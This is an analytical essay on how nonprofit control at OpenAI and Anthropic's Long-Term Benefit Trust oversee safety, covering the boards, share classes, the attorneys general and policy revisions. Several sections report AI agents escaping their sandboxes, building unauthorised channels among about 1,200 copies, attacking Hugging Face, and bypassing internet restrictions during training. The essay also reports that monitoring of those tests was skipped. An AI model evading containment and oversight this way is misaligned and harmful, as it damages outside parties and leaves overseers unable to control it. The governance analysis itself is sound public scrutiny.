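### The attorneys general

Most outsiders could only ask the state to act. In 2025, critics of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, quoted Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". That May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

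This was the most effective outside enforcement of the period, and it happened without a trial. Musk's lawsuit, the letter and public criticism were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so it is impossible to say how much the officials achieved alone. OpenAI needed the officials' cooperation to complete the restructuring, which gave them a power that Musk lacked.

An attorney general's power over charities is better suited to protecting a charity's control and assets than to checking safety tests. The officials could ask who would appoint OpenAI's directors, but nothing suggests that they examined whether GPT-4o's testers had enough time. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over the containment of its experimental models. The suit came four months after the company's models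 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

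## What changed at OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring?

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent more than a year reviewing. Until then, the nonprofit's mission had formally come before investors' returns in every decision. The mission now has that priority only on safety and security. On other matters, OpenAI Group's directors may balance it against profit. The remaining priority covers safety commitments, and the attorneys general put it into written terms that OpenAI can't change alone. Less than nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

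### The new owners and their rights

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance interests on the rest |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | General control | Appoints and can remove directors; its committee approves safety-related actions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | 26% at the start, plus a right to more shares |
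| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |
| Attorneys general | General supervision of a charity | The same, plus specific terms that OpenAI accepted |

Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation would own about 22%, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring.

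The Foundation alone can appoint the Group's directors, regardless of these percentages, because it holds a special class of share, Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those normally carry no vote.) Other shareholders can remove directors but can't choose their replacements. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation objects, nearly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support the removal.

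The Foundation's right to more shares takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, so it would have to be worth at least around $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, presented the same incentive as a benefit, because a more successful company would give the Foundation more money for its charitable work. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the Foundation could receive, so outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive is.

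The restructuring also reduced the nonprofit's ability to keep AGI off the market. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. The new terms removed that exclusion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). It needs revenue to pay for them, and holding back a model would delay that revenue.

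### The safety terms

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for the terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes about it. OpenAI can revise its own safety framework alone but not these terms, though it could still break them.

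The most important clause for safety requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. An ordinary public benefit corporation's board could weigh the sales it would lose by delaying a model for a safety test, but OpenAI Group's board must ignore them. Its directors could still release the model on schedule if they sincerely believed that doing so was better for humanity.

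OpenAI also hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues, so it is unclear when the clause applies. If management treats a release date as a commercial question, the directors may never apply the stricter rule.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The memorandum keeps it as a committee of the Foundation's board instead of moving it to the Group. A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's safety-related actions. The details are in that contract and in a board resolution from September 2024, and as of early September 2026 OpenAI had published neither.

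The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who doesn't sit on the Group's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors receive about safety. Members of the old board sometimes learned about releases after the public did, and this access helps with that problem. But it only guarantees Kolter the information that reaches the Group's directors, so he may not hear about a failed test if staff don't report it to the board.

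The committee can demand safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the model is within the risk limits of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to keep that framework or to tell Bonta before weakening it. OpenAI only has to notify him of material changes to the committee's authority and of certain changes to the mission, the ownership or the Foundation's rights. The memorandum therefore protects the committee's authority much better than it protects any particular safety commitment.

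The Group must also give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This support could matter a great deal because the committee's members are part-time directors who need experts to check what the company tells them. As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group.

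Other clauses require OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and give directors who serve on both boards training in their duties. Foundation directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior Group executives must be available every quarter. The Group must also publish OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. But that promise isn't in the Group's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding.

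Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured similar terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Her power partly makes up for a weakness in PBC law, which lets almost nobody outside the company sue.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

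The Foundation is supposed to supervise the Group, but in early September 2026 nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Kolter, who chaired the Safety and Security Committee. Because the committee consists of Foundation directors, all its other members were also directors of the company it oversaw.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions.

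His appointment met the deadline with about seven weeks to spare. It also added a director who can question technical claims himself, which arguably matters more than his vote. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, so Christiano and Kolter would need votes from four of them to win a full board vote.

The overlap between the Foundation's and the Group's boards is less of a legal problem on safety than on other matters, because directors who sit on both must consider only the mission in both roles when deciding a safety issue. In practice, though, the same people would have to notice and correct their own mistakes. For example, directors who had approved a test programme on the Group's board would be judging it again for the Foundation.

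Many of the directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors in September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a large OpenAI customer. Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's services. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. The memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies.

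### The critics' report card

A year after the agreement, critics of the restructuring published an *OpenAI Report Card*. They had written to Bonta in May 2026 arguing that the boards' structure couldn't ensure independent oversight, so they were not neutral. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. They called Christiano's appointment a public relations move made during an uproar over the company's safety.

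Their strongest evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total. These deals make it harder to believe that the directors would ignore money when deciding about a safety test, though they don't show that anyone skipped one.

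The report card is less reliable on safety. It says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but the wording changed in a tax filing, and the memorandum preserved the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate. It also says in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. Finally, it says that the Foundation must properly staff the committee, but the memorandum only requires the Group to meet the Foundation's reasonable requests for resources.

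OpenAI's own account is much more favourable. When the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote in OpenAI's announcement that it preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

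Kolter has since offered some evidence against Weissman's view. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two model delays and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. But Kolter didn't publicly name the models or say what was wrong with them, and both delays may predate the restructuring, since the committee already had its powers in 2024.

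Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony at the same trial. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the Group was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety, playing down the Foundation's most important power over the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private software.

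OpenAI had several chances to stop this, according to the company's disclosures and press reports that Not For Private Gain collected:

- Agents were using an improvised message board by 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed it that month but didn't understand what it meant.
- On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
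- On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it, which also erased the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- The agents found another way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't used its monitoring systems, which check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. It had previously stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems inside the company. Failing to monitor the tests went against the spirit of that position, but it broke a commitment only if OpenAI had promised to monitor tests as well as models in everyday use.

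Employees made the known decisions before the attack. There is no public sign that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the June warning or the July crash, although both fell within its remit, which covers the safety of model development. Either the committee didn't know, and the restructuring hadn't fixed the old board's lack of information, or it knew and let the tests continue. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. That oversight is the Foundation's only visible role in the episode.

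The committee's power to halt releases was little help here, because the models that escaped included one that OpenAI hadn't released. The committee can also demand safeguards during development, but it would have needed to hear about the problem within days to do so in time.

### The pauses and the shelved release

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, its next flagship model, until the work met stricter security rules. It had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

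These pauses were expensive, and they are among the clearest examples of OpenAI keeping a demanding promise. But OpenAI had also said that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version didn't specify the safeguards such a model would need. It still hadn't done so when it rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards instead of following standards it had set beforehand. Setting standards beforehand matters because a company under pressure to release a model can easily decide that its existing safeguards are enough.

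OpenAI had also weakened its commitments in a less obvious way. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to $1 million under the California law, but the policy demands less than the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, while the new policy says only that it "may" seek outside input.

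In late September OpenAI stopped work again after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

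Press reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Not For Private Gain reviewed the committee's record in early September, after the August pauses, and its only evidence that the committee had delayed anything was still Kolter's testimony. Management also had other reasons to be careful after the attack, including an official investigation and a planned stock market listing. The pauses show that OpenAI could make a large sacrifice for safety, but they are weak evidence that nonprofit control made it do so.

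### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the Group in San Francisco.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

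According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure is OpenAI's own and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The complaint describes other serious incidents, including access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information and an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

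Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and "timely information" about its operations. If his account is accurate, that arrangement did not get him the information he needed for the investigation.

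OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reports exist and are unusually detailed, but they don't settle the dispute over obstruction, because a company can publish a lot about one incident and still withhold information about dozens of others.

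Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted only 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but an order on how OpenAI must test its models would matter far more. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

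The two claims rest on laws that apply to any business, so Bonta could have brought them against a company without a nonprofit parent. The complaint's opening allegations also treat the Foundation and the Group as one company, so they provide little evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew. The lawsuit is therefore mostly evidence about state regulation. It would be more useful evidence about corporate structure if the court examined whether the Foundation had properly supervised the Group.

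### Delaware and the stock market listing

Delaware isn't a party to the California lawsuit. In October 2025, its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, declined to object to the restructuring but promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety", and said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Because the Foundation and the Group are both Delaware corporations, she is well placed to ask whether the Foundation's directors neglected their duties.

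A stock market listing may put more strain on OpenAI's structure. In June 2026 the company confidentially filed for a listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it, so outsiders didn't get the kind of detail about control that Anthropic's public documents gave.

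The Foundation could keep its Class N shares after a listing, and the Group would need its approval to create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up those shares, and with them the right to choose the Group's directors. The Foundation would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked him to revisit the agreement before the listing and check that the Foundation can provide independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

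### Before and after

OpenAI's record since the restructuring looks better on releases and worse on containment. Before the restructuring, the company rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. In 2026 it paused expensive training and shelved a finished model. But it also let agents communicate outside their sandboxes for about two months, and it learned of the agents' attack on another company after the victim had disclosed it.

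More capable models could explain both changes. OpenAI's models in 2023 couldn't have organised hundreds of agents to break into another company, so a weak sandbox would have caused less trouble. OpenAI also didn't have to act on its promise to restrain a model with Critical abilities until a model came close to that level. It might have had the same accidents and announced the same pauses without restructuring.

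Timing also complicates a before-and-after comparison. The Safety and Security Committee, the main safeguard in the new structure, already had its powers in 2024, and the memorandum largely preserved them. The October 2025 restructuring therefore changed the ownership and the directors' duties much more than it changed who reviews a model. The membership of the boards, the legal penalties for breaking a safety framework and OpenAI's plans to go public also changed within a year of the restructuring.

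Comparing OpenAI with other developers over the same months would help separate these causes. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, although neither company had restructured as OpenAI had. OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, but similar failures at three companies with very different owners suggest a shared problem with testing models that are good at hacking.

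## Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold Anthropic to its commitments?

The OpenAI Foundation gains when OpenAI's share price rises, and most of its directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids both problems, because its single share pays nothing and none of its trustees sits on Anthropic's board. But the trust's main power is to choose directors, and the directors it chose became a majority of the board only in April 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic dropped its most demanding safety promise.

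### How the trust got its board seats

Anthropic created the trust's special shares, Class T, when it closed its Series C fundraising round in 2023. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise from one of five to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. In the same round, Anthropic gave its new investors a board seat.

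The trustees were slow to use these rights. The table follows the reconstruction by loops, with dates for 2026 from Kingston, a business ethics professor who has studied the trust's influence.

| Date | Change on the board | Directors chosen by the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
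| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. That met the four-year deadline with more than a year to spare. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, four and a half months later.

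It is uncertain who chose Liddell, because Anthropic didn't mention the trust when it announced his appointment. The charter gave common shareholders two seats, and loops assigns these to Dario and Daniela Amodei, which would make Liddell the trust's choice. Kingston thinks Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president, among the trust's directors. If he is right, the majority announced in April was much less independent than it sounded. The reading by loops seems likelier, because common shareholders would naturally fill their two seats with founders, but it is an inference.

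The empty seat mattered because, under the charter in force in October, the chief executive breaks ties on the board. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the vote. He can't break a tie when he has a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would leave him in his job anyway. The trustees could have fixed this weakness at any time by filling the seat. Finding a suitable director may be hard when so many technology executives compete with Anthropic or do business with it, but choosing directors is the trust's main task, and it had left the seat open for months.

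### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats with one-year terms, and loops notes that the unpublished trust agreement may contain extra rules on how trustees choose their successors.

Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
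- Richard Fontaine leads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security, and used to advise Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, which gives the US government scientific advice on national security.

The fifth seat was empty, so the trustees then had one vacancy to fill on the trust and another on the board.

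Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Two of the others, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had left by the spring of 2024. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who came from the charity world, left around the time that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Cuéllar had also left by the time Kingston listed the trustees later in 2026.

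Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to its prospectus. Shah fits the social enterprise category, Fontaine and Stubbs national security, and Bernanke public policy, but none of them built a career in AI safety.

Kingston similarly thinks the trust represents concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI much less well. He notes a partial exception in Bernanke, who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Stubbs, a physicist who advises on national security, joined after Kingston wrote. Stubbs can at least follow a technical argument, but can't fully replace an AI safety researcher such as Christiano.

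### What each class of share can do

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting power for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
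| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
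| T | The trust | The election and removal of Class T directors | None |

The Class F share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders keep 50.1% however many shares the company sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and four of the seven can normally direct it, as Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei therefore can't control Anthropic by himself the way Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

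If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes normally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the resolution passes. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a vote only when the founders lack a majority. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, this rule depends on a quorum, and some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

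The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, whose votes add to the 50.1%. Their holdings in the revised prospectus, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including stock options and other rights to shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, so the founders had roughly a tenth of it before the listing. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they will keep their Class F votes if they do.

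### Who would win a dispute

Who wins a dispute over a director depends on which seat the director holds. The trust alone elects and removes the Class T directors, who must make up a majority of the authorised seats (at least four of seven). The founders' 50.1% applies to every other seat.

The founders now fill the seventh board seat, which used to represent investors with preferred shares. They also fill the two seats that the Amodeis occupied. Only the trustees can fill Kreps's old seat, because it belongs to the trust.

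Because of this split, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive if they voted together, but they couldn't remove him from the board. He could stay on as a director, with a vote and access to board papers, for as long as four founders supported him. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, Sam Altman lost his job as chief executive and his board seat at the same time.

The board must approve an amendment to Anthropic's charter before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors can stop an amendment from reaching the shareholders. The founders can block any amendment that needs a general shareholder vote, and they can pass one without other shareholders' votes unless the charter requires more than a simple majority. To give up public benefit corporation status, for instance, Anthropic would need the agreement of both the founders and at least one director chosen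 by the trust. Changes to the Class T share have their own conditions.

The founders would win a vote on a shareholder resolution unless they were deadlocked. The trust's share carries no vote on resolutions, so the trustees couldn't help outside shareholders pass a request for Anthropic to restore a safety commitment.

The board and the managers it supervises decide whether to release a model, without a shareholder vote. The trust's influence over that decision therefore depends on what the directors it selects know and are willing to insist on.

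### Can the founders and employees override the trust?

Critics have long suspected that stockholders could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or end it, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June also concluded that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The paper still described Anthropic's model as better than OpenAI's, though not because Anthropic had resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

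Loops found nothing in the company's charter, as amended in September, that allowed the trust to be abolished without its consent. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. He concluded that any power to abolish the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. He also found references to a voting agreement, also unpublished, that might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

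Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded instead from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Loops described the charter before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend it again, whereas Mowshowitz described the structure that would apply afterward.

The new Class E shares make Mowshowitz's reading plausible. They carry no right to profits, and employees can't use them to elect directors or vote on ordinary resolutions. The trust's powers are one of the few important matters employees can still use them to vote on. If that is their purpose, the ability to undo the trust has moved from outside investors towards the founders and their staff.

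That would protect the trust from an investor who wanted faster releases, but not from a united company. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 because they preferred their chief executive to the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees might make the same choice, and many own shares that could lose value if a release were delayed. Under Mowshowitz's reading, they could side with the founders by voting, without threatening to resign.

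Overriding the trust would still be much harder than outvoting it. The founders would have to persuade employees, and a listed company would struggle to hide a change in who elects most of its board. The trustees can therefore probably win an ordinary disagreement over one of their directors, but they are much less secure in a crisis where founders and staff agree that the trust itself is the problem.

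The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Standard reports that the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer's attempt to replace directors.

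Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't committed to its mission obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors a lot of freedom, so they would be a poor substitute for trustees who chose the directors carefully.

### The committees that handle safety and nominations

In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust chose both of them, so management had no vote on the committee. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because Novartis can't sell a drug until trials show that its benefits justify its risks, which is similar to how a frontier safety framework works. But a regulator makes the final decision about a drug, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is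 safe enough.

Neither member is an AI specialist, unlike Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. California's agreement with OpenAI also protects that committee's power to halt a release. Without such protection, the full board can normally overrule a committee or change its members. The trust's directors would therefore need their majority on Anthropic's full board to be sure that it supports the committee.

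Another committee nominates directors and oversees governance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to control nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" and has put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Standard attributes that status to the trust's power over the board, so a rule based on the trust's control helps a founder take part in choosing candidates.

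The exemption probably has little practical effect. The founders already decide who fills the three seats outside the trust's control, and the exemption doesn't give Daniela Amodei a vote on the four seats the trust controls. Her position would matter more if the trustees relied on the committee to find candidates for those seats. Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

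### The policy revision of February 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to pause when a model's abilities had outgrown the company's safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

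Anthropic revised its commitment openly, before announcing that any model had triggered a pause, so it did not breach it. But the revision removed the promise that would have cost the company the most to keep, and that a trust with no financial stake seemed well suited to protect.

Anthropic's argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while a less careful one continues, the second may reach dangerous abilities first, and the pause may make the world less safe. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list by its critic Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But this argument would justify continuing in almost any close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

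The trust had little power to stop the revision. Under version 2 of the policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees had no veto. On the day version 3 took effect, the trust had chosen at most three of the six directors, and Liddell had been on the board for only eleven days. If all three had opposed the change, the vote would have been tied, and Dario Amodei would have won it if the tie-breaking rule in the October charter already applied.

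Lack of power is a weaker excuse for the trust's inaction in the months that followed. If loops is right about who chose Liddell, the directors chosen by the trust could have outvoted the others and restored the promise between 14 April and 22 May. After Kreps left, the trustees could have recovered their majority by replacing him. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz discussed in late October, still included the abandoned promise.

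The directors the trustees chose may have agreed with version 3. The trustees don't tell them how to vote, and a sensible director could accept Anthropic's argument about rivals. Outsiders can't tell agreement from reluctance because the trustees advise the company in private. The comparison with other developers is more informative. Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no such trust, weakened similar pledges, so the trust doesn't appear to have made Anthropic's pledge more durable.

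Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, with no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of models. OpenAI published a less demanding second framework too, in May 2026, which makes it harder to attribute the weaker documents to either company's structure.

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money or political support, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology-related requests very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each one.

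These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety or principle. But founders who cared about safety might have made the same decisions without the trust, so the decisions show little about its effect. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. Its leaders seem more willing to make large sacrifices in particular cases they judge important than to bind themselves in advance.

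### Choosing directors or overruling managers

The trust's defenders can reply that these tests don't fit its job. Anthropic describes the trust as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. The trustees don't set strategy or approve releases. Directors see confidential information, question managers and vote, so choosing directors who will insist on good safeguards may be more effective than having trustees intervene from outside.

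If the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic to its commitments by choosing good directors, the public would see very little of it. A director might ask for another month of testing, the managers might agree, and Anthropic might later announce the model without mentioning the delay. A long record without open conflict would therefore be expected whether the trust chose its directors well or did nothing.

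The events at OpenAI in 2023 give this defence some support. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive but lost the support of staff and investors within days. Experienced directors might prepare such a decision better and explain it more convincingly. Hastings ran Netflix for over 25 years and has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Investors would find it harder to disregard his judgement than that of directors they had barely heard of.

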